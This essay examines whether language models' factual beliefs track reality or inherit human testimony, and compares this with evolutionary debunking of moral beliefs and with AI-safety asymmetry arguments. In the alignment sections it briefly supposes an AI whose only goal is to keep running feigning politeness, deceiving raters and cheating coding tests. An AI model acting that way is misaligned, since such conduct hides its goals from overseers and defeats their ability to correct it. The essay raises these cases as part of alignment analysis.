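# Do language models' factual beliefs track the world or inherit human testimony?

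## What do testimony, tracking and next-token prediction mean?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers contain many facts, from the boiling point of ethanol to the rules of cricket, and the models learned most of them from things people wrote. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model's factual beliefs depend on how the world is or only on what people have reported about it. The question is of interest partly because some writers on AI safety hold that training makes a system's factual beliefs more accurate but does nothing comparable for its moral beliefs.

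### The report chain

A model's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia traces back to decisions by the Australian parliament, which chose the district in 1908 and moved there from Melbourne in 1927. Legislators, clerks and reporters were present and wrote down what happened. Later writers, most of whom had seen none of this, copied the fact into atlases, school books and pub quizzes. Decades later, an AI company trained the model on much of this writing, and the model now completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". We can call this causal route, from the world through human observers and their text to the model, a *report chain*.

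Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the same causal route for cats. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a text-only model's activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside it as it processes a prompt. The connection is indirect, unlike a cat's effect on a retina. They offer this as one answer to critics who think a system without senses has no connection to anything outside text. It answers that objection, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate, since false rumours have causal histories too.

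The reliability of a chain of testimony depends heavily on where it starts. *Source contact* is the degree to which the people at the start had contact with the facts they report. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, testimony depends on more basic sources such as perception and memory, which do not depend on testimony. A chain must therefore start with someone who observed the fact. Source contact is nearly as good as possible for Canberra, because the people who first reported the decision were in the building and some of them had voted on it. It is much worse for the size of a Persian army in Herodotus, though a model may complete sentences about both with equal fluency.

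### How a model learns from text

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how a language model predicts the next token. Software first splits the text, such as "The capital of Australia is", into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which add information from earlier tokens to each list. By the top layer, the list for "is" includes information from "capital" and "Australia". The model uses that list to compute a *probability distribution*, which gives every token in its vocabulary a number, with the numbers adding up to one. For example, "Canberra" might get 0.60, "Sydney" 0.15, and "trombone" almost zero.

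During training the actual continuation is available, because somebody already wrote it. The *loss* measures how far off the model was. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln P(next token | preceding tokens)

If the text goes on with "Canberra" and the model gave that token 0.60, the loss is about 0.51. At 0.95 it would have been 0.05, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6, so confident misses are expensive. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that fix how it turns input into output), whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

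new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

The same thing happens again for the next batch of text, over trillions of tokens in all.

The formula compares the model's predictions with the training text, not with the facts about Australia. Suppose 90 per cent of the training passages that open in exactly this way continue with "Canberra" and 10 per cent with "Sydney", a common mistake. If the model splits its probability between those two cities only, its average loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to "Canberra". This loss is smallest at p = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 would have a higher loss, about 0.47. The loss therefore rewards matching what writers wrote in a given context, including their mistakes. The formula does not settle the much harder question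 of whether any system could do this across most of human writing without also learning the facts.

All of this describes *pretraining*, the first and largest phase. It produces a base model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. When asked a question, it may continue with another question, as an exam paper would. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations, then on people's rankings of its answers or on written principles, and for some tasks on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. The model almost certainly acquired its belief about Canberra in pretraining, and post-training mostly affects whether it gives the answer plainly when someone asks. A rater who marks "Sydney" as wrong does correct the model, but the rater probably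 learned about Canberra from a school book too.

### Sensitivity and safety

A belief *tracks* a fact if the belief would probably have been different had the fact been different. Philosophers have two standard ways of making this precise. Both use possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone, ordered by how closely they resemble what actually happened.

Robert Nozick proposed *sensitivity* in 1981. A belief that p is sensitive when the believer, using the same method, would not hold it if p were false. We test this by considering what the believer thinks in the nearest world where p is false. As Becker and Black point out in *The resilience of sensitivity*, Nozick reserved the word "track" for beliefs that also meet a converse condition, that the believer would hold the belief if p were true.

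Whether the model's belief that Canberra is the capital tracks the fact depends on how the fact might have been different. The most natural alternative is that parliament settled on another town, such as Dalgety, which it selected in 1904 before changing its mind. Reporters and mapmakers would then have written "Dalgety", and the model would complete the sentence with "Dalgety". The belief passes the tracking test in this case because every link in the chain between the fact and the model would have changed too. But suppose the government moved the capital last month, after the developers had finished collecting text. Like a hermit with an old atlas, the model would still answer "Canberra", because its only connection to the city is text collected before the move.

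To test a belief for *safety*, we instead start from the belief and consider how easily it could have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives several versions. For Ernest Sosa, a belief that p is safe if p would be true if the person believed it. For Timothy Williamson, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Duncan Pritchard allows a few errors in the less close possible worlds but none in the closest. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is an example of an unsafe belief. Someone glances at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true, but a glance slightly earlier would have produced a false one.

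Whether the Canberra belief passes this test depends on what counts as a similar case. A model retrained on a different sample of the web would very likely still answer Canberra, since so many texts agree. If those are the similar cases, the belief is safe. But similar cases might also include different wordings of the question. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. If rewording the question similarly changed the model's answer from Canberra to Sydney, its belief would be no safer than the belief about the clock.

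In some formulations, Williamson also counts errors about other matters against a belief if the same method produced them. If a model's method is "going by the training text", then every date it gets wrong for an obscure battle counts against its belief about Canberra. Those errors no longer count if the method is "going by what thousands of texts agree on about capital cities". How broadly to describe a method is called the generality problem, and it remains open. For beliefs that come from testimony, Sandy Goldberg, whose argument Becker and Black summarise, suggests that the best description of the method includes the speaker and her own process of forming the belief. Applied to a model, this would bring the observers at the start of the report chain into the test, which seems right.

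A belief can meet one of the two conditions, sensitivity and safety, without meeting the other. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Mary owns an unreliable thermometer that happens to read her temperature, 38°C, correctly. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But the thermometer could easily have given a wrong reading, so her belief is unsafe. The belief that one is not a brain in a vat may well be safe, but it cannot be sensitive, because a deceived brain in a vat would hold it too.

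The sensitivity test is harder to apply to mathematics. Since 42 × 17 = 714 in every possible world, there is no world where it is false in which to test the belief. Williamson and Pritchard avoid this problem by also considering similar beliefs that the person could easily have formed. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between that equation and a false one could easily have ended up believing the false one. The same difficulty arises for moral truths, if they are necessary, and so for debunking arguments, which hold that beliefs lose their justification if their causes are unrelated to their truth.

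### What counts as testimony

*Testimony* is what people tell others is true, in speech or writing. Philosophers disagree about a more exact definition. The simplest view in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is that to testify is to assert. C. A. J. Coady also requires the speaker to offer the statement as evidence, to have the competence or authority to make it, and to direct it to people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Elizabeth Fricker sets no limits on the subject matter or on the speaker's relation to it. Her broad sense suits training text better, because both experts and cranks write web pages, and Coady's conditions would exclude the cranks. Even in the broad sense, much training text, such as novels and computer code, is not testimony.

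Whether a model's own answers are testimony is a separate dispute. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires a reasonable intention to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the audience reasonably take an act of communication as conveying information. A user who asks for the capital of Australia and believes the reply has something close to hearer testimony, if a model's output is an act of communication. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the blogger TsviBT argues that model output doesn't qualify as testimony, because readers care mainly about the mental elements behind the words, and text from models, as of that year, had no such elements behind it. Either way, the text used to train the model was largely testimony.

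### Whether models have beliefs

A *belief*, as used here, is an internal state of a model that stores a claim as true and guides what the model outputs and does across contexts. Having beliefs in this sense doesn't imply consciousness. A single right answer is not enough for a belief. Fierro and colleagues start from high confidence in a claim relative to its rivals, such as confidence that Australia's capital is Canberra rather than Sydney or Melbourne. They then define a stricter notion, which also requires the system to believe whatever follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. A model that believes Canberra is the capital should deny that Sydney is, and should direct a tourist who wants to see the capital to the right airport. Even humans don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so coherence is better treated as a matter of degree.

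Some researchers think that nothing in a language model should be called a belief. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such a system stitches word sequences together by probability, without reference to meaning, and called it a "stochastic parrot". Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model only computes which words are likely to follow which, so its inner workings cannot be sensitive to truth. He considers talk of a model's beliefs a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

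Levinstein and Herrmann quote both and argue that each makes the mistake of inferring a system's means from its goal. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make it. Likewise, a model that only predicts tokens might do so by keeping track of what is true. Suppose a model has to predict the name of a city in a news story it has never seen, about a senator who flies home to Perth after a late vote, glad to leave that city's winter cold. A model that stores where Australia's parliament sits has an advantage over one that has only seen "capital of Australia" next to "Canberra". Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about physics textbooks, and add that training keeps the weight settings that reduce error, so if tracking the world reduces error, training selects for it. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "the training objective is prediction"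 to "prediction is all the model does" the redescription fallacy.

The reply shows that a predictor could have beliefs, but not that any model does. Levinstein and Herrmann concede this. They say that some environments put little pressure on a system to have accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all, and they regard the question as largely empirical. There is also disagreement about whether next-token prediction alone can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's doubt that it is the right sort of objective for this. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that post-training can supply that function, because developers then reward outputs for factual accuracy, among other things. Goldstein and Levinstein think the pressure to predict may be enough.

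Even they do not attribute full belief to models. On most theories, a belief also disposes its owner to act, and a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They consider two ways around this problem. Each conversation may involve a separate, short-lived agent with its own beliefs, or a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the shifting answers. In the second case, the instability would be a sign that the model's outputs do not match its beliefs. Agents that carry out long programming tasks strengthen the case for belief because their plans stay coherent over many steps, although the goals come from the user and the agents may start each session with no memory of the last. Researchers can test for belief in the weaker sense without settling this question. It requires a state that yields "Canberra" across rewordings and tasks, and altering that state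 must change the output.

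## Why is factual training thought to track truth better than moral training?

The *asymmetry claim* holds that training corrects an AI's factual beliefs towards the truth but does nothing comparable for its moral beliefs or values. Two arguments support it. Some moral philosophers argue that natural selection gave humans fairly accurate beliefs about their surroundings but would have given them the same moral beliefs whether or not those were true. This argument can be adapted to AI training. Some AI safety researchers argue that training corrects a system's mistakes about the world more reliably than it corrects the system's goals. One can accept either argument and reject the other.

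### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. It starts from the premise that natural selection has strongly shaped what people value, indirectly, by favouring inherited tendencies to experience some actions as called for. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures that took kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered moral views would probably be different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right.

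Realists must then explain how selection relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would reach the truth only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. Street argues that reflection can't correct this, because we can only test some of our values against others. If selection distorted all of them, the values we use for testing are as suspect as the ones we test.

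William FitzPatrick thinks that people with moral training can grasp through reflection what makes cruelty wrong, and that this grasp explains their belief. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that reflection has to start from a prior sense of what counts as cruel or unfair, which evolution shaped. He compares the moral thinker to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him bad data. Thinking hard about the data will not make them accurate. The scientist may know enough from other experiments to spot the errors, but in McKay's view moral thinkers have no such independent knowledge.

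Suppose instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped moral truths survived and reproduced more successfully. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival adaptive link account, moral judgements helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. A parent who thinks she ought to feed her child is more likely to feed it, and so to have grandchildren, whether or not the thought is true. The adaptive link account is simpler because it doesn't require moral facts. It also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than their own group. That tendency is hard to explain as a grasp of moral truth, as the tracking account would have to, since many people now think it is wrong.

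An animal that fails to notice a lion may be eaten by it, so lions themselves are part of why accurate beliefs about lions are useful. Not every truth is useful in this way. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency radio waves, and the necessary organs would use energy. Moral truths, at least as many realists conceive of them, cannot injure anyone, so it is hard to see how detecting them would have helped our ancestors.

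Koon (2021) points out in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that all selection favours survival and reproduction, so it is a confusion to summarise this contrast, as people often do, by saying that selection favours survival rather than truth. We should ask which effect of a trait helped its owners. Eyesight helped by giving accurate information about food, mates and predators, while the moral sense, on the leading accounts, helped by getting people to cooperate in small groups.

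Both halves of the dilemma have critics. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether morality is a product of natural selection in the way the argument requires. Street thinks that if the dilemma succeeds, we should give up realism rather than our moral beliefs.

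### Joyce's argument

Richard Joyce draws a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). A Harvard lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), sets out his reasoning in steps. His evolutionary story begins with help between relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act when

r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so help that costs the helper one unit of reproductive success must bring a sibling more than two. For a first cousin, with an r of one eighth, it must bring more than eight. Later, selection also favoured help between non-relatives who could return it, along with hostility to those who took help and gave none. Joyce thinks that a mere desire to help would have been too unreliable, since desires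 give way to tiredness and temptation. A belief that one *must* help holds up better, so selection favoured a disposition to form such beliefs.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Humans evolved to make moral judgements because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.
2. Making these judgements would have helped even if the judgements had not been true.
3. So humans would have evolved to make them even if they had not been true.
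4. So humans evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So these judgements are unjustified.

The second step is essential. Mathematical judgements presumably evolved because they were useful too, but this doesn't show that they evolved regardless of whether they were true. For someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, the belief that one was still inside was useful because it was true.

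To support the move from the fourth step to the fifth, Joyce describes John, who is paranoid about Sally and would believe that she was out to get him whatever she did. Sally might be out to get him, but John's belief gives us no reason to think so. His belief is not sensitive, in the previous section's terms. McKay notes that other debunkers appeal to safety instead, arguing that if humans had evolved to be more like bees, they might have felt a duty to kill unproductive males. Others, including Joyce in a summary quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Debunking and Dispensability*, stress that the evolutionary explanation of moral belief never presupposes that any moral belief is true.

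Critics have two main replies to the second step. The first returns to the problem of necessary truths. If basic moral truths could not have been false, the step has no clear meaning. The second is that the same features make helping both useful and right. For example, cooperation helps people survive and live well, and that may also be why it is good. Selection would then have led people towards moral truths without anyone detecting them. But this reply assumes that living well is good, and a debunker will ask how we know that.

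Koon tests this kind of reply with a story about an alien species. The aliens believe that nobody may enter certain regions of their planet, simply because those regions are forbidden. Visiting scientists find evidence that the regions were once radioactive, and that selection favoured ancestors who stayed away. Koon thinks that the aliens should then lose confidence in their belief, and that they could not restore it by insisting that the regions feel forbidden. They would need evidence that does not depend on that feeling. In his own version of the debunking argument, Koon requires the same kind of independent evidence for human moral beliefs. This requirement seems reasonable for the aliens, but it is very demanding for humans, since nobody can check a moral belief without using some moral judgement.

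### From natural selection to gradient descent

We can restate the debunking argument for AI by replacing reproductive success with low loss. Koon's correction still applies. Gradient descent always favours lower loss, so we should ask whether a belief lowers the loss *by being accurate*.

Suppose a model learns to write railway timetables, and the developers score each one by running it on the real line. If the model has a false belief about how long a train takes to climb a hill, its trains arrive late and it gets a worse score. The hill helps explain why the true belief reduces the loss, just as the lion was part of the explanation in the animal's case. Now suppose human raters reward the model for answering that it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. The answer scores well because the raters agree with it. If they had thought such promises trivial, training would have produced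 the opposite answer. If breaking the promise were in fact fine but the raters still condemned it, training would have produced the same answer, so Joyce's second step seems to hold.

In one respect the argument is stronger for AI than for humans. Biologists can only infer what selection favoured in our ancestors, whereas developers know the loss function because they chose it. Gradient descent also acts on particular answers, not just on broad inherited tendencies.

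In another respect it is weaker, because raters, unlike the wind that blows a boat towards Bermuda, have views about right and wrong and often try to judge correctly. If they have some moral knowledge, training can pass it on, much as a school book passes on the capital of Australia. The debunking argument therefore applies to a model's moral beliefs only if it, or some other sceptical argument, applies to the people whose judgements the model learned from. The railway example also makes factual training look more reliable than it is, because the developers test the timetables on real trains, whereas a model in pretraining only predicts text.

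### "Reality hits back"

The AI safety argument is mainly about what a system wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 21, he first claims that questions about the environment have close to a single right answer. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and in his phrase "reality hits back". Gradient descent then corrects the mistake in a way that tends to fit with what else the system has learned, because true beliefs about the world support one another.

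He contrasts this with the choice of a *utility function*, which ranks outcomes by how much a system wants them. Many different utility functions are internally coherent, and a system could still endorse any of them after reflection. Two systems might forecast the wheat harvest equally well even if one wants everyone to have bread and the other wants the price of wheat to rise, and the actual harvest would not be evidence that either goal is wrong. A goal can also match what the developers want in every training case but differ elsewhere, and then training won't correct it.

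Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only for reproductive success. Human abilities still worked far outside the environment in which they evolved, and even took people to the Moon. But human desires stopped serving reproduction, as the invention of contraception shows. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than *alignment*, the match between a system's goals and those its developers intended.

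Others who share this view add that a reasoning flaw that makes a model bad at chemistry will probably make it bad at economics too, so training in either subject tends to correct the flaw. But a model can care less about human welfare without being worse at either subject.

Critics reply that only the loss function corrects a model in training, and developers decide what it penalises. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, training will correct indecent behaviour as much as false statements. The critics are right that gradient descent treats the two kinds of error alike. The disagreement is over whether people can write a loss function that picks out the right values.

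Defenders of the asymmetry doubt that moral training reliably produces the intended values. They argue that a model whose only goal is to keep running may get the same score as one whose goal is to be polite, if it has worked out that polite answers will help it keep running. A model that has acquired half of the intended values also faces no automatic pressure to acquire the rest. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, which a model learns when it learns to predict their ratings, and that a system can sometimes get a high rating by deceiving the rater.

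In response to the point about half-learned values, the critics argue that feedback can become more detailed as a model improves. Once the model has stopped telling outright lies, trainers can start penalising misleading half-truths, as long as they can recognise them. False factual beliefs can also escape correction if nothing in training depends on them, so factual and moral training differ in degree, depending on how good the available checks are. People can discover a factual error without looking for it, as when a bridge collapses because an engineer miscalculated, but they have to look for a mistaken goal to find it.

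### Does alignment generalise further?

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. One reason he gives is that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Almost anyone can see that a cure for malaria would be good, but very few people could develop one. He also argues that a model learns a lot about human values in pretraining, because people write about them constantly. Post-training then only has to direct the model towards values it already represents, which should take much less data than teaching them from scratch.

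This is a good reason to expect a capable model to know what people would want in an unfamiliar situation, but less reason to expect it to act on that knowledge. More recent defences of Yudkowsky's side focus on this gap, on the grounds that even badly designed training tends to make a model more capable. A model that finds a way to cheat on a coding test has still learned something about code, but not the honesty its developers hoped to teach it.

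They also argue that capable systems correct their own factual errors after training. An assistant that swaps two time zones will book meetings at the wrong times, and can trace the problem back to its mistake. If training has also made it slightly too keen for users to depend on it, it may notice this too, but whether it sees the tendency as a fault will depend on the values it already has. Street made the same point about human reflection. A model that wanted its values to match what its developers intended would have a reason to correct any that didn't, but the developers would first have to train that desire into it successfully.

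### Four things the debate runs together

Suppose a landlord asks a model to draft a notice evicting a tenant in January. The model may believe that the temperature will fall to minus ten and that the tenant has nowhere else to go. These are *factual beliefs*. It may believe that most people in the town would disapprove of the eviction, which is a *belief about what people think right*. It may also believe that the eviction would be wrong whatever the town thought, which is a *moral belief*. The model's *motivation* may lead it to try to talk the landlord out of the eviction, or simply to write the notice.

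A belief about what people think is right is a factual belief about people. Human text is very good evidence for it because people usually know their own opinions, although those who write most may not be typical. We can easily mistake such a belief for a moral belief, since either could lead a model to output "That would be wrong." But when most people are mistaken, a belief about their opinions can be true while the corresponding moral belief is false. For example, a model trained only on the writings of slaveholders could be right about what they approved of and still be wrong about slavery.

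The debunking arguments compare factual beliefs with moral beliefs. Although Street counts desires among the attitudes that selection has shaped, her dilemma is about whether our evaluative judgements are true. Yudkowsky compares factual beliefs with motivation, and his argument would work even if there were no moral truths. Millidge's case is strongest for beliefs about what people think is right, and it needs a further step to apply to motivation. The reply about loss functions shows that developers can train behaviour, but good behaviour could come from a moral belief, a wish to please, or a correct guess about what raters like.

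A con artist may know that fraud is wrong, and a model with true moral beliefs might also have no inclination to act on them, so training true moral beliefs would not be enough to make a system safe. Nor would a safe system show that its training had tracked moral truth, since a model might be reliably kind even if its moral beliefs tracked nothing. The objection that follows challenges the comparison between factual and moral beliefs and mostly does not affect Yudkowsky's claim about motivation.

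According to the *collapse argument*, a language model gets both its factual and its moral beliefs from text that people wrote, so training corrects both towards what people say. If that is right, factual training has no connection to the truth that moral training lacks, and the asymmetry claim fails for language models.

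## Does predicting text reward knowing the world or knowing what people write?

The collapse argument assumes that a model trained on human text learns what people say rather than how things are. One reply is that nobody could predict what people will write about floods, wars and chemistry without knowing a good deal about those subjects. Whether this reply works depends on what lowers a model's loss in pretraining and on how much the training text depends on the facts.

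### The lowest possible loss

In the Canberra example, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the proportions in the text. The same holds for any text. Suppose that, after some opening words, writers continue with token x a fraction P(x) of the time, and the model gives x the probability Q(x). The average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

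H(P) is the entropy of the continuations, which measures how much they vary, and no model can reduce it. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an extra loss that is zero when the model's probabilities equal the writers' proportions and positive otherwise. The model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 had an extra loss of 0.14. If 90 per cent of the passages had continued with "Sydney", a model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 would have had the lowest loss.

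Statisticians call a scoring rule like this *proper* because a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the actual frequencies. Cosma Shalizi concludes from this in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025) that fitting a language model is an attempt to reproduce the distribution of its training text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that no model can do better on average than the process that generated the text, since that process is a perfect model of itself.

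Truth can therefore affect the loss only by affecting what people write. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a feature of the preceding text is irrelevant to the loss if it leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. If every book gives the same wrong date for a battle, and no other text hints at the right one, the right date would not help a model predict the text.

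However, most passages longer than about a dozen words occur only once, so a model cannot find the proportions by counting. It has to generalise from similar passages, and people disagree about what it must learn to do that well.

### Why prediction might require knowledge of the world

Predicting the next word well often requires information that isn't in the nearby words. In an example from *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), a model that sees only the last few words of a passage might predict "three course menu". A model that has inferred that the passage is about friends in a bar can give more probability to "beer" or "wine".

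*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes a test passage in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 continued the passage by having Penny add that Jack will get a top and Janet say that she will get him one. The continuation is grammatical and stays on topic, but it makes no sense. Andreas argues that a reliable way to continue a story, and perhaps the only really reliable one, is to infer what situation the words describe, work out what could happen next, and then predict how someone would describe it. Later models no longer make this particular mistake.

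Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation. He reasoned that text has statistical patterns because people think, feel and act in certain ways, so a system that compresses those patterns well enough must capture some of what produces them. In a conversation reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and called this process a projection of the world.

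Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) adds that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" only had to multiply two primes, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 8633. Similarly, scientists can read a result off their instruments, but a model predicting the results section of their paper has to work it out from the description of the experiment. Knowledge also helps a model predict mistakes. If it knows how addition works and that a pupil forgets to carry, it can predict that the pupil will write 47 + 38 = 75.

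Yudkowsky was mainly answering the claim that a system trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it. His examples show that the reward for knowledge doesn't stop at the human level. But a critic pointed out in the comments that knowing the lowest possible loss doesn't help much in predicting how close a real system will get to it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't factor large numbers in this way, however much it would reduce the loss.

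The argument is most convincing for text that hardly depends on anyone's opinions, such as server logs, laboratory measurements and tide records. A harbour gauge prints the height of the water every few minutes. Nobody chooses the numbers, and the best way to predict the next one is to learn how the tide rises and falls. Market prices are a mixed case, because the clerk who records the price of wheat doesn't set it, but the price partly depends on what buyers believe about the harvest. Even with the tide gauge, the model is trained to predict the printed number rather than the actual height of the water, so if the gauge reads ten centimetres too high, the best prediction will be too high by the same amount.

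Good compression also doesn't guarantee a model of the world. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, point out that a dataset can be compressed in many ways, and that several processes lie behind ordinary text, including grammar, the ways people pose and answer questions, and the physical events people describe. A model might capture the first two well and the physical world only in part. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on a box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. This example from a 2023 model shows how a system can answer a physics question correctly by relying on familiar wording.

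### Models as cultural technologies

Other researchers deny that predicting text is a way of finding out about the world. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish processes that seek truth from processes that pass on what others have said or done. In perception and scientific theorising, people try to reconstruct the world from data, and new evidence can overturn their conclusions. The goal of transmission is a faithful copy. Children who watch an adult open a box may copy every step, including a tap on the lid that does nothing. Such copying helps a culture preserve complicated skills, but it doesn't teach the child how the box works.

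On this view, large language models, like writing, print and libraries, are *cultural technologies* that give people access to what others have learned. Yiu and colleagues say that nothing in the models' training objective is designed to seek truth. They also note that a model's output probabilities mix two kinds of uncertainty. A model may give two continuations equal probability because it lacks information that more data would supply, or because the matter is random, like a coin toss.

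They tested the contrast by asking for a way to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which does; and a stove. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time, GPT-4 76 per cent, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, only 9 per cent. They concluded that learning from large amounts of existing language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. However, both OpenAI models had learned mainly by predicting text, so the gap between them suggests that the training objective alone doesn't explain the older model's low score.

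Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a vast amount of information about production into one number, which buyers can use without knowing the details. Farrell and colleagues see language models as similar summaries of human text, useful but incomplete. Because these models are trained to reproduce the probabilities of text on average, they tend to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that a model may give no sign that it is in a situation where it is unreliable.

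I find the comparison with prices helpful, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

A baker who sees the price of flour rise can tell that wheat is probably scarce without hearing about the failed harvest, because the harvest affected the price. A summary of what people know can therefore track the world, though less precisely than direct observation. Farrell and colleagues also say that models have no conception of truth and falsity. This claim doesn't follow from the comparison, and only evidence about what happens inside trained models could establish it.

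### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (learning by acting and receiving rewards), made a related objection in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that a model of the world would let a system predict what will happen, whereas a language model can only predict what a person would say. Patel replied that a language model also predicts what comes next, the next token, and is corrected if it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond.

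For much text, predicting what people write requires knowing about the world, because predicting what an honest, careful observer will write about an event is very close to predicting the event. For example, when a chemist writes "I added the acid and the solution turned", the next word is "pink" because the solution turned pink.

Another reply, in Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares language models to the brain. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next input, which comes from the senses, and it builds a model of the world to do so. If that is right, learning by prediction is compatible with knowing the world. But the comparison does not show that text is as good a source as the senses, because light from a tiger reaches the eye whether or not anyone chooses to report the tiger.

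Sutton is more convincing when he says that training text does not respond to what the model does. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain drug died more often than those who didn't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it mostly to the sickest patients. Someone who could give the drug to patients at random would find out which. A model in pretraining can learn the answer only if somebody has already run such a trial and written about it. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton gave language models some credit, saying that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

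### Ten reporters

A small calculation shows how much predicting a report can differ from judging whether it is true. Ten reporters write about whether a dam held during a storm. Beforehand, the dam was equally likely to hold or break. Each reporter is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the dam held or broke, and all ten write that it held.

Suppose they visited the dam separately and made their mistakes independently. The probability of ten such reports is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, if the dam held, and 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, if it broke. The reports are therefore nearly 4,800 times as likely if it held, and the probability that it held is 0.9998. But an eleventh reporter is no more reliable than the others and will write "held" with a probability of only

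0.9998 × 0.7 + 0.0002 × 0.3 ≈ 0.70

A model that predicts the eleventh report at 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. If it instead used 0.9998, the probability that the claim is true, its average loss would be more than 2.5.

Now suppose that one reporter visited the dam and the other nine copied her story. The ten reports are then no better evidence than hers alone, so the probability that the dam held is 0.70. But the next copy will almost certainly say "held", so a model does best by giving that word a probability close to 1. The model should be far more confident about the next report than about the dam, whereas the reverse is true when the reporters are independent.

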